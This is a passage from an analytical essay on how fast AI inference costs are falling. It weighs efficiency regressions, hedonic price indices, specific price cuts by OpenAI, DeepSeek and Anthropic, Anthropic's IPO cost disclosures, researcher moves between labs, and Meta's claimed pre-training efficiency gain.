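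To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the regression with open-weight models alone. Anyone with the chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. The yearly fall was 4.6x for GPQA Diamond and 4.7x for mathematics. They then allowed for hardware, which they took to get 30% cheaper each year:

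4.6 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2 and 4.7 × 0.7 ≈ 3.3

Their estimate that algorithms improve about 3x a year comes from this. It covers everything except hardware and margin, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. It applies to the compute used for running models, not training them.

In the hardware step, Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43, but the Epoch AI page they cite for it reports performance per dollar improving by around 30% a year. That implies a divisor of 1.3, a small change that would leave about 3.6x. A larger uncertainty is whether price per FLOP is the right divisor. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6x, so the useful output of each unit of compute must have risen about 1.8-fold. If something similar happened in 2024 and 2025, part of the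 3x may come from faster memory, better connections between chips or better serving software.

The 3x figure also depends on looking only at the frontier. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2x a year, less than the hardware improved. They reasonably point out that a model can look inefficient on one test because developers built it for another purpose, such as speed. For outside support, they cite an experimental study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. If that is the total for two years, it comes to about 1.8x a year, which supports their conclusion that efficiency is improving but is a slower rate than 3x.

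### What open-weight prices leave out

Restricting the sample to open-weight models is a sensible way to remove the effect of profit margins on prices, but it also excludes methods that closed labs keep secret. Those methods appear in open-weight models only after somebody leaks them, rediscovers them or distils their results.

In the mathematics results, costs fell 11.7x a year with all models included and 4.7x a year with only open-weight ones, a ratio of 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to growing competition among closed labs. But the two regressions would have given the same numbers if closed labs had kept their margins constant and improved their private methods 2.5 times faster than open-weight developers did. The method, which is meant to estimate shared progress, would then have counted the closed labs' secret progress as competition.

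Some evidence supports their reading. Among models scoring 40–60% on GPQA Diamond, closed-model prices dropped suddenly but open-weight prices didn't. A price war would produce this pattern, but so would one lab releasing a cheaper model. Across all of GPQA Diamond, the remainder is only about 1.15x. The mathematics intervals also overlap, running from 5.3x to 26x for all models and from 1.9x to 11x for open-weight ones, so there may be no real difference to explain.

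In any case, a rate would miss a steady lead. If a closed lab's methods were always three times as efficient as those in open-weight models, and both improved 3x a year, the two rates would be identical and the remainder would be 1x, even though the closed lab was a year ahead. Gundlach and colleagues argue that open-weight models trail the frontier by between a few months and a year, so the technical trend should be roughly the same for both. That is a fair claim about the trend, but it also means that no one can infer the size of the lead from the open-weight trend.

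Closed labs also don't have to pass savings on to customers. If a lab finds a way to run its model at a third of the cost, it can leave the price alone and keep the difference, and the discovery won't show up in prices. The 3x is best read as a rough estimate of shared progress in running models cheaply, not as a lower or upper limit on what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google know privately.

### Average prices across the market

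The cheapest model at each score is a small part of what is for sale. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to build the sort of index that a statistical agency might use for computers. Agencies usually track the price of each product from month to month. By that method, token prices fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because companies rarely change the price of a model already on sale. The method compares each model only with itself, so it misses the gain in quality when a better model arrives at about the price of the old one.

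Zhu's alternative is a hedonic index, which holds quality constant by regression:

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

Zhu measures capability on a scale fitted to thousands of benchmark scores, much like the ECI. The month effects give the change in price for a fixed capability. In the version Zhu specified in advance, this price falls by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Average posted prices rose slightly over the period, so all of the fall comes from better models selling at about the same prices.

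A 40% annual decline is a factor of only 1.7x, far below 5x to 10x. Much of the gap comes from how models are weighted. Zhu's index gives little-used models the same weight as popular ones. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a related version of the index fell about 7x a year unweighted and 21x when weighted by tokens sold. The dates also differ, and most of the fall came in a few months when small, cheap models appeared. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) also finds slow declines within market tiers, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models (1.9x a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones (1.6x a year).

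These rates don't contradict each other, but anyone inferring progress in methods has to decide which models represent the state of the art, and that decision can change the answer more than any correction for hardware.

### When tokens get cheaper and tasks don't

A customer who wants a bug fixed cares about the total cost, and with reasoning models the number of tokens became the least predictable factor in that cost. Epoch AI has published an analysis arguing that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible in large part because it teaches models to use longer outputs productively. Training that improves a model's score can therefore also make that score more expensive to achieve.

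Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available models on their benchmarks rose between 3x and 18x a year, even as tokens generally got cheaper. Among the price-performance leaders on GPQA Diamond, scores rose by 1.30 a year in log-odds, but by only 0.68 with the cost of the test held fixed, so about half of the apparent progress came with higher spending per answer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that per-task costs have risen because models now complete longer tasks, and puts the cost at roughly 3% of what a person would charge. That may well be right, and it is another reason not to take rising costs as a sign that methods have stopped improving.

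The number of tokens needed for a task can also fall. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score on a low reasoning setting with 5 million. If GPT-5.2's list price per token were three times as high, a comparison of list prices would show an increase even though the cost of running the test had fallen almost threefold.

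It is harder to establish whether tasks have become cheaper on average. Zhu calculated three versions of a per-task price index. Two rise, by 0.31 and 0.79 a year in logs, and the one specified in advance falls by 0.48, but all three intervals include zero. The weak point is the token counts, which Artificial Analysis measured only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. Zhu reported a per-task result in the first version of the paper and withdrew it in the revision. Zhu says the data can't settle whether the market-wide price of a task has risen or fallen, so the dataset doesn't support quoting a yearly fall.

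In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated with much more confidence that the lowest cost of reaching a given performance was falling 13-fold a year. The underlying study, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, looks for the cheapest option across models, reasoning settings and token limits. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set these lowest costs, so they can't be used to test this estimate. The lowest cost could fall 13-fold a year while the average bill stays flat, if most models on sale cost far more than the cheapest option or if customers keep moving to longer reasoning.

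### Tokenizers, caching and small models

A developer can replace the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, along with the model. If the new tokenizer cuts the same page into 20% more tokens, the page costs 20% more at the same list price per token. A tokenizer that produces fewer tokens has the opposite effect. Studies that multiply prices by the tokens actually used, as Gundlach and colleagues did, correct for this, but comparisons of list prices do not.

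Caching discounts reduce what customers pay below the list price. An AI agent working through a long task sends much of the same text with every request, and the provider can save its earlier processing of that text and charge less for the repeated part. If 90% of the input is repeated and billed at a tenth of the normal rate, the input bill is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19% of what the list price implies. A provider that introduced such a discount would cut the cost of agent work several-fold without changing its list price. The saving in compute is real, but it comes from how the provider serves the model.

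There is little historical data on these discounts. Gundlach and colleagues could ignore caching for GPQA Diamond because few tokens were repeated. Repeated tokens made up a significant part of the cost of SWE-bench Verified, so there they had to apply current cache prices to the past. Zhu's index uses list prices and leaves out caching discounts, batch rates and negotiated contracts. If discounts grew, the prices customers paid fell faster than these studies show.

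Small models that do unusually well on tests cause an error in the other direction. Epoch AI thinks that developers have shaped their training around benchmarks more often since 2024. A cheap model tuned this way passes the threshold and makes prices appear to fall faster, though a customer with different questions wouldn't get the same quality. Of the nine older benchmarks that anchor the capability scale and that Zhu could test, six behaved differently for newer models, as they would if the questions had leaked into training data. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it cut the estimated yearly fall in log prices from 0.51 to 0.34, and from 0.89 to 0.38 in the version that takes the capability scores at face value. This pattern doesn't prove that questions leaked, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways.

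Distillation also makes small models cheap, because the developer has already paid for the large teacher model and the price of the small one only has to cover running it. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini account for about two-thirds of the biggest single-month fall in Zhu's index, in September 2025, and GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini account for nearly all of the fall in May 2025. If these models were distilled from larger ones, as Epoch AI infers for OpenAI's "mini" models, several of the sharpest price falls on record came from compressing capability that OpenAI already had.

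## Single price cuts and the costs behind them

A trend fitted to many prices mixes causes that are hard to separate. A single price change can be easier to explain, either because the developer gives a reason or because the model stays the same. The table lists six changes, two of them increases.

| Price change | Output price per million tokens | Same model? | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
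| Claude 3.5 Haiku, November 2024 | $1.25 → $5 | No, replaced Claude 3 Haiku | Margin |
| DeepSeek-V3, February 2025 | $0.28 → $1.10 | Yes | End of an introductory discount |
| OpenAI o3, June 2025 | $40 → $8 | Yes | Serving method and margin |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | $1.68 → $0.42 | Same size, new attention method | Published method |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | $75 → $25 | No, replaced Opus 4.1 | Unknown, perhaps a smaller model |
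| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Reportedly 20% lower | No, replaced Opus 5 | Unspecified gains in efficiency |

### The same model at a fifth of the price

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025 and cut the price by 80% on 10 June, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI said the model was unchanged and that it had optimised the software that runs it. The ARC Prize Foundation repeated its puzzle tests and found no difference in performance. A better training method or a smaller model therefore can't explain the cut, which leaves serving method, hardware and margin as possible explanations.

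OpenAI attributed the price cut to its serving method, but a reduction in margin probably contributed too. Two days before o3 came out, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, an ordinary model without reasoning training, at $2 and $8. If the two models are about the same size, which OpenAI has not confirmed, OpenAI could already generate o3's tokens profitably at that price while charging five times as much. Some premium was reasonable, because a reasoning model writes long answers and the chips have to reread a growing record of the text for every new token. But a fivefold premium seems high.

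Even if better software had doubled the number of tokens OpenAI got from each chip, the markup would still have had to fall 2.5-fold to produce an 80% price cut. Anyone tracking the lowest price of o3-level performance would have recorded a fivefold improvement in one day, with no change in how well OpenAI could train models.

### DeepSeek's published method and published costs

DeepSeek explained its price cut of 29 September 2025 much more fully. An ordinary Transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work for a text of L tokens grows roughly with L². DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp uses a small, low-compute component to score all the earlier tokens, then applies the full comparison only to the 2,048 that score highest. Near the model's limit of about 128,000 tokens, the full comparison covers roughly one sixty-third of the text.

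DeepSeek made the new model by training an existing one, V3.1-Terminus, a little further. The two models are the same size and have about equal benchmark scores, so the comparison has unusually few confounders. The new model runs more efficiently, with almost no change in capability.

The method alone doesn't determine the size of the price cut. By DeepSeek's measurements, it lowers costs slightly for short texts and several-fold for very long ones, but the company cut its output price by 75% for texts of every length. It must have based that figure on its mix of customers and the margin it wanted.

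The size of a price cut also depends on the starting date. Earlier in September, DeepSeek had raised the price of its standard chat model from $0.27 to $0.56 per million new input tokens and from $1.10 to $1.68 for output, and had ended its night-time discounts. After the later cut, input cost $0.28, slightly more than in August, and output cost 62% less than in August.

This cut came too late to be a useful sign of hidden progress, because DeepSeek published the method, the model and the new price on the same day. Its researchers had described a related form of sparse attention in February, so a reader of their papers had seven months' more warning than someone watching prices.

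DeepSeek has also disclosed what it costs to serve its models, which closed labs almost never do. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, it used an average of 1,814 H800 chips to run V3 and R1. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that came to $87,072. The chips handled 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of which DeepSeek had already processed and saved, and produced 168 billion output tokens. At R1's list prices, the day's traffic would have brought in $562,027, about 6.5 times the cost.

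Actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, DeepSeek charged less at night, and people used its website and app for free. The costs also exclude research and staff. Even so, the figures are good evidence that DeepSeek was not selling R1 at a loss to win customers when it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1. DeepSeek could have covered the rent of its chips at a fraction of R1's price.

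DeepSeek's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the chips' capacity was used. The new input and the output total 434 billion tokens. At two operations per active parameter per token, processing them took about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 20% of what the chips could have done at their top 16-bit speed. An outsider who assumed 10%, as in the earlier example of serving costs, would have overestimated DeepSeek's costs by a factor of two and attributed its low prices to a thin margin instead of good engineering.

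### New models at lower prices

Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for every Opus model from March 2024 until November 2025, when it launched Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25. The efficiency of its largest models probably neither stayed flat for those 20 months nor tripled overnight, although a chart of list prices would suggest both.

Anthropic didn't say why the price fell. It kept selling Opus 4.1 at the old price, which suggests that it had not simply found cheaper hardware or decided to accept lower margins on everything. A smaller or sparser model would explain the cut, but outside estimates of model size aren't precise enough to confirm this. Competition may also explain it, since OpenAI and Google were selling their leading models for $10 to $12 per million output tokens that month, and Anthropic may have decided that few customers would keep paying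 $75.

Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.5, at a medium effort setting, matched the best score of Sonnet 4.5, its mid-range model, on a test of fixing software bugs while using 76% fewer output tokens. The output price was $25 for Opus and $15 for Sonnet, so the output for the same score cost 0.24 × 25/15, or 40% as much. Training a model to reach the answer in fewer steps is a real improvement in method, but a comparison of list prices alone would show only a two-thirds increase.

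Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, combined both kinds of saving. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes Anthropic's claim that the model cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If list prices fell by 20%, as reported, the rest of the saving follows:

0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

Customers were paying for about a quarter fewer tokens per task, or saving an equivalent amount through caching. Anthropic also says Fable 5.1, the larger model it released the same month, cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25%. Anthropic attributes both reductions to "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency" and says it made them "while preserving our margins".

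If that means the percentage margin on each model stayed the same, Anthropic's own cost per task must have fallen by about 40% too. The statement is stronger evidence than a launch announcement because Anthropic made it to prospective investors and could be liable for misleading them. But "efficiency" could mean a smaller model, better serving software, cheaper chips or shorter answers, and only some of these are algorithmic.

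Competition may still explain the timing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, partly because customers disliked several of its models and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. A company can reduce its costs in spring, keep the savings, and lower its prices only in September, when a rival launches something better. The price cut would then reflect real progress, but that progress would have happened months earlier.

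OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reportedly nearly matches GPT-6 Astra's performance at about a fifth of the cost, but these are two separate models, so the gap is not a price cut. Sol could be smaller, trained on Astra's outputs, or able to use fewer tokens. Astra's price may also include a premium for being the best model available, as o3's probably did.

Even a small gap between "close" models can take a lot of compute to make up. On the Rosetta Stone scale, a model only 0.1 units behind another, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, would need 1.8 times the training compute to catch up using the same methods. Some of the fivefold saving could therefore come from accepting a slightly weaker model.

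### When prices rise

Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, in October 2024 at the same price as the model it replaced. When it released the model in November, it charged four times as much, saying the price reflected the model's greater intelligence. The cost of running the model can hardly have quadrupled in two weeks. Anthropic had decided that customers would pay more for a better product. A month later, it cut the price by a fifth.

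DeepSeek's price increase in February 2025 had an even simpler cause. V3 had gone on sale in December at an introductory price, and when the offer ended, the output price of the same model almost quadrupled. The increase isn't evidence that DeepSeek's methods got worse. The introductory price deserves the same caution, since an analyst who looked for the cheapest model at V3's level in January would have recorded a temporary discount as progress.

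### Anthropic's costs per dollar of revenue

Outsiders normally see prices but not costs. Anthropic, a closed lab, disclosed its costs on 26 October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The accounts list the cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, separately from research and from sales and marketing.

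According to figures from Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent $1.02 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2025 and took in $1.16 billion. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion and took in $16.29 billion. The cost of serving customers fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents, a sixfold drop. Meanwhile, the price of an Opus token fell threefold, and the price of a Sonnet token didn't change.

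It would be a mistake to read the sixfold drop as a sixfold gain in efficiency. Cost divided by revenue is the inverse of the average markup, so on its own it shows that Anthropic's markup rose from about 1.1 to 6.8. Getting from there to the cost of a token requires a price:

cost per token = average price per token × cost per dollar of revenue

If the average price Anthropic received for a token stayed the same, the cost per token fell sixfold. If the average price fell to a third, as Opus's list price did, the cost fell 18-fold. If the average price doubled because customers moved to more expensive models, the cost fell only threefold. Revenue and costs alone aren't enough to determine which of these happened.

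Some of the drop also depends on what Anthropic counts as revenue and as a cost of serving. The next table shows how much.

| Measure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 88 cents | 15 cents | 6.0x |
| Cost of revenue plus free use (upper estimate) | 98 cents | 19 cents | 5.3x |
| Cost of revenue, with added partner fees taken off 2026 revenue | 88 cents | 18 cents | 5.0x |
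| All compute and infrastructure | $2.01 | 55 cents | 3.7x |
| All compute and infrastructure, with added partner fees taken off 2026 revenue | $2.01 | 66 cents | 3.0x |

The cost of revenue excludes free use of Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates cost at most $119 million in the first period and $640 million in the second. If Anthropic had moved free users out of the cost of revenue between the two periods, the improvement would be partly an accounting change, but these sums are too small to account for most of it. Even if free use cost nothing in 2025 and the full $640 million in 2026, the fall would still be 4.7-fold.

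Sales through other companies' clouds have a similar effect. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud company bills the customer and keeps a fee. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic books these sales gross, counting the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as a sales and marketing expense. These fees rose by $2.7 billion in a year. Because they are included in revenue but not in the cost of serving, serving looks cheaper per dollar of revenue.

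Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool for training, research and customers, and it doesn't disclose how it decides the split. On the published figures, serving accounted for at most 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 27% a year later. If the true share had stayed at 44%, serving would have cost 24 cents per dollar of revenue in 2026, not 15. The measure that includes all compute doesn't depend on the split, but it can fall just because revenue grew faster than research spending.

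Even the most cautious row shows a threefold fall, so accounting can't explain all of it. But there are several possible commercial causes for the rest, and none of them requires a better algorithm.

The mix of customers also affects the cost per dollar of revenue. Business users mostly pay for each token, while many individuals pay a fixed monthly fee and can use far more tokens than that fee would buy at list price. Suppose businesses use half of all tokens and pay $10 per million, while subscribers use the other half and pay the equivalent of $2 per million, for an average of $6. If the business share rises to 90%, the average becomes $9.20, and the cost per dollar of revenue falls by about a third with the same models, chips and price list. At Anthropic, more than 11,900 business customers spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 the year before, according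 to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

Usage limits can work in the same way. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly limits for subscribers, mainly to restrain the heaviest users of its coding tool. Each dollar those subscribers spent then bought fewer tokens, although the monthly fee hadn't changed.

Fuller use of capacity also lowers a lab's cost per token. Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead and says that this base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". When customers arrived faster than expected, revenue grew while the bill for that compute stayed the same. A lab's models can therefore get cheaper to run just by becoming more popular.

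Scarce compute also helps keep prices up. Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than compute. A company in that position has little reason to pass on savings, and it can give its limited capacity to the customers who pay most. Tom's Hardware suggests that the shortage also held down Anthropic's serving costs, because the company couldn't run more chips to meet demand.

A developer can also improve its gross margin by spending more on training to make a model cheaper to serve, for example through distillation or by training a small model for longer. This works because the cost of building a model counts as research, as OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* explains. OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 would drop from about 85% to 55.5% if half of research spending counted as a cost of revenue. The choice of half is arbitrary, but counting some research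 spending this way is fair, because Anthropic has to keep paying for new models. Those less than six months old brought in over 80% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

### The quarter when costs rose

A week after the first filing, Anthropic added its results for July to September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, while an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme and $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at a much higher price than under its long contracts.

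CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives a compute cost of $18.8 billion for the first nine months. Subtracting $8.95 billion for the first half leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. By this measure, Anthropic became a fifth less efficient in the quarter when it released Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

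The short-term contracts could account for the whole increase. If Anthropic used none in the second quarter, and they cost about 50% more than long-term ones, the third quarter's compute would have come to 48 cents per dollar at long-term prices, the same as the second quarter's. Digitec guesses in *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* that the end of temporary discounts on compute from SpaceX also raised costs. Both explanations concern chip rental prices. If high rental prices can hide the gains from better methods for a quarter, low prices could have made those gains look larger than they were over the year before.

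### What the split of compute adds

The filing may be more useful for estimating the growth of research compute than for measuring efficiency. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion a year later, roughly a fivefold increase.

If Anthropic's biggest training runs grew in the same proportion and a dollar bought the same amount of compute, models built with unchanged methods would have gained 0.168 × ln(4.9), or about 0.27 units, using the usual slope of the Rosetta Stone scale. That is roughly half of a typical year's progress at the frontier. Compute would have contributed more if chips got cheaper, and less if a larger share of the money went to experiments or internal use. The estimate is crude, but it starts from Anthropic's spending and doesn't depend on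 a benchmark score or a list price.

Over the same year, the list price of Sonnet stayed at $3 and $15 while Anthropic replaced the model with better versions and the share of revenue it needed for serving fell sharply. A lab's methods can therefore improve a lot while its prices stay the same. Prices can also fall without any progress in training, and perhaps with little in serving, as when OpenAI cut the price of o3 without changing the model.

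## Researchers moving between labs

A lab can avoid revealing a method in its papers and prices, but the researchers who developed it can still leave for another lab. Outsiders interpret such moves in two ways. Some expect the new employer's models to improve, because the researcher knows methods it lacked. Others infer that the new employer already has better methods than the old one, because someone able to judge chose to go there.

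Researchers moving from lab A to lab B can be evidence that either lab is ahead. A probably has the better methods if B is paying for what the researchers know, but B probably does if they are moving because they admire its research. The number of moves is therefore weak evidence of which lab is ahead without information about who moved, when, and for how much money.

### How knowledge spreads through job changes

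Economists call it a spillover when one firm benefits from research that another firm paid for. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), argued that the law can't fully keep information inside a firm and that employees spread it when they change jobs. In AI, some of the most useful information they bring may be about what failed. Suppose a lab tests ten ideas at $5 million each and only one works. A researcher who remembers which one worked can save a rival up to $45 million on failed tests without taking any files.

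A firm that understands this will pay to keep such people. Pakes and Nitzan (1983), in *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel, Research Employment, and the Establishment of "Rival" Enterprises*, worked out what contracts it should offer. Suppose a lab would lose $60 million in profit if a rival learned its method, while the rival would gain only $40 million, because competition between them lowers prices. The lab could then pay the researcher up to $60 million to stay, while the rival could justify paying at most $40 million for the method. On this reasoning, the people with the most valuable secrets should move least, and those who do move will tend to know things that are old or widely shared. The argument is weaker if the researcher cares about something besides money, or if the rival also wants the person's skill.

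Patent citations have been used to trace some of the knowledge that engineers carry between firms. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) followed inventors of important semiconductor patents between firms and checked which earlier patents were cited by later ones. Knowledge stayed local in some regions more than others, and engineers' moves between local firms helped explain the difference, especially in Silicon Valley. Secret AI methods have no comparable citation record.

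OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all have major offices in California, where the law voids non-compete clauses, the contract terms that stop an employee from joining a competitor. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology cluster around Boston, where employers could enforce such clauses. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that computer-industry workers in Silicon Valley changed employers unusually often. So did those elsewhere in California, which suggests a statewide cause such as the law.

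Better evidence that the law matters comes from Michigan, which lifted its own ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* that inventors there changed employers less often afterwards. The drop was larger among those with narrow technical specialities, which many people who train large models also have. This evidence doesn't measure how much secret knowledge moved with the inventors, but it suggests that California labs leak more than they would in a state that enforced non-competes.

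According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, California strengthened its ban on non-competes in 2024 to cover agreements signed in other states. Google DeepMind is based in London and can restrict departing employees more. Fortune (2025) reports that it was using non-competes of six to twelve months for some researchers. A delay of that length could remove much of a secret's value, since even a threefold advantage lasts less than a year at the rates compared earlier.

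Epoch AI points out that researchers move from labs with little compute to labs with a lot, as well as the reverse, so job changes don't necessarily help the followers more. It also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. They could have skipped many of those experiments if hiring, gossip and published papers had given them the leaders' full recipes.

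### Counting the moves

The best recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Lab | People hired for each one who left | Period | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
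|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Nolan gives no figures for xAI.

It is tempting to read the ratios as a ranking by how good insiders think each lab is. However, they depend heavily on growth. If a lab grows by a fraction g in a year and a fraction d of its staff leave, then

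hires per departure = 1 + g/d

If every lab lost 10% of its staff each year, Anthropic's growth rate would give a ratio of about 16, OpenAI's about 11 and DeepMind's about 4. Most of the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind could come from how fast Anthropic is expanding, which depends on its revenue and investors as well as its research.

By the same formula, a ratio of 22 implies that roughly 7% of Anthropic's staff left in a year, and a ratio of 5.7 implies roughly 21% at OpenAI, assuming both labs grew at their average rate in 2025. *#2 AI Labs*, which appears to reproduce a 2025 report by the venture-capital firm SignalFire, reports that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. This means Anthropic lost about 11% of staff a year and OpenAI about 18%. So Anthropic seems to keep people better than OpenAI, but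 by much less than the hiring ratios suggest.

Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. According to the 2025 figures in *#2 AI Labs*, engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and for DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly eleven. If these are ratios of head counts, the labs' sizes explain part of them. When one lab has four times as many engineers as another and the same fraction of each moves to the other, four times as many people move from the larger lab to the smaller as move the other way.

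Zeki also found that 19.2% of people leaving DeepMind and 15.6% of those joining specialised in language and multimodal models, which Nolan describes as a net loss. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one it lost. If that ratio held all year, about 19 of these specialists left and 31 joined for every 100 departures, so their number would have risen even though their share of DeepMind's staff fell.

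The bigger problem with inferring a transfer of secret methods from these counts is that they leave out important people and details. Zeki excludes managers and executives, who may know more than anyone else about how a lab's methods fit together. It includes everyone with the title "member of technical staff", which some labs give to both new graduates and famous researchers, and it can't show what each person had access to. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind, but their expertise in predicting protein structures may have little to do with training Gemini, Google's main language model.

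The Chinese technology publication 钛媒体 reported in *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) that Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI on 18 June 2026, and that John Jumper announced a day later that he was going to Anthropic. Shazeer helped invent the Transformer and was co-leading Gemini, while Jumper won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. A table of researcher flows would count each man as one person, but Shazeer is much more likely to have known how Google trains its language models.

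Counts based on press reports identify individual researchers but miss almost everyone who isn't famous. Keenable's *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind*, compiled from news coverage, lists 43 moves by 38 researchers from February 2025 to August 2026. A similar chart, Keenable's *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gave way to a 2026 scramble*, has 48 moves, while Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* has 14 for nearly the same period. The totals differ so much that they are of little use. However, the largest route in the 43-move chart, from OpenAI to Meta, is probably real. Twelve researchers took it, ten of them in June and July 2025.

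### Meta's new recipe

Meta offers the best test of whether hiring transfers methods between labs, because it hired many people from rivals within a few months and later published a figure for how much its training had improved. Its Llama 4 models disappointed most reviewers in April 2025. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg then offered researchers at other labs packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares.

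The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it had rebuilt its pre-training over the previous nine months, changing the architecture, optimisation and data selection. It says the new recipe can reach the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". That timeline puts the start of the rebuild around July 2025, just when the new staff were arriving.

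To get this figure, Meta trained a series of small models with the new recipe, fitted a scaling law to them and compared how much compute the old and new methods needed for the same performance. The result is a compute-equivalent gain calculated by a company that knows its own compute. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters, and Meta's model card gives about 22 trillion training tokens, so the usual formula puts its training compute at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. With a tenfold gain, the new recipe would need about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to match it.

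An estimate from small models can be wrong if the curve bends. Suppose performance rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute in the fitted curve, and Meta extrapolates across a hundredfold increase, expecting 20 more points. If the true slope is 9, the model gains only 18, and making up the other two points takes 10^(2/9), or about 1.7 times, as much compute. The tenfold gain would then be about sixfold. Meta's extrapolation may have been short, since 2 × 10^23 FLOP is a small run for the company. Meta could also have checked the estimate at a larger scale with Muse Spark itself.

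The figure doesn't show how much compute Meta used for Muse Spark. It also covers only pre-training, while much of the finished model's improvement probably came later. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that Muse Spark scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, compared with 18 for Maverick. But Muse Spark is a reasoning model and Maverick isn't, so the 34-point difference includes the effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers, and doesn't confirm or contradict the tenfold claim.

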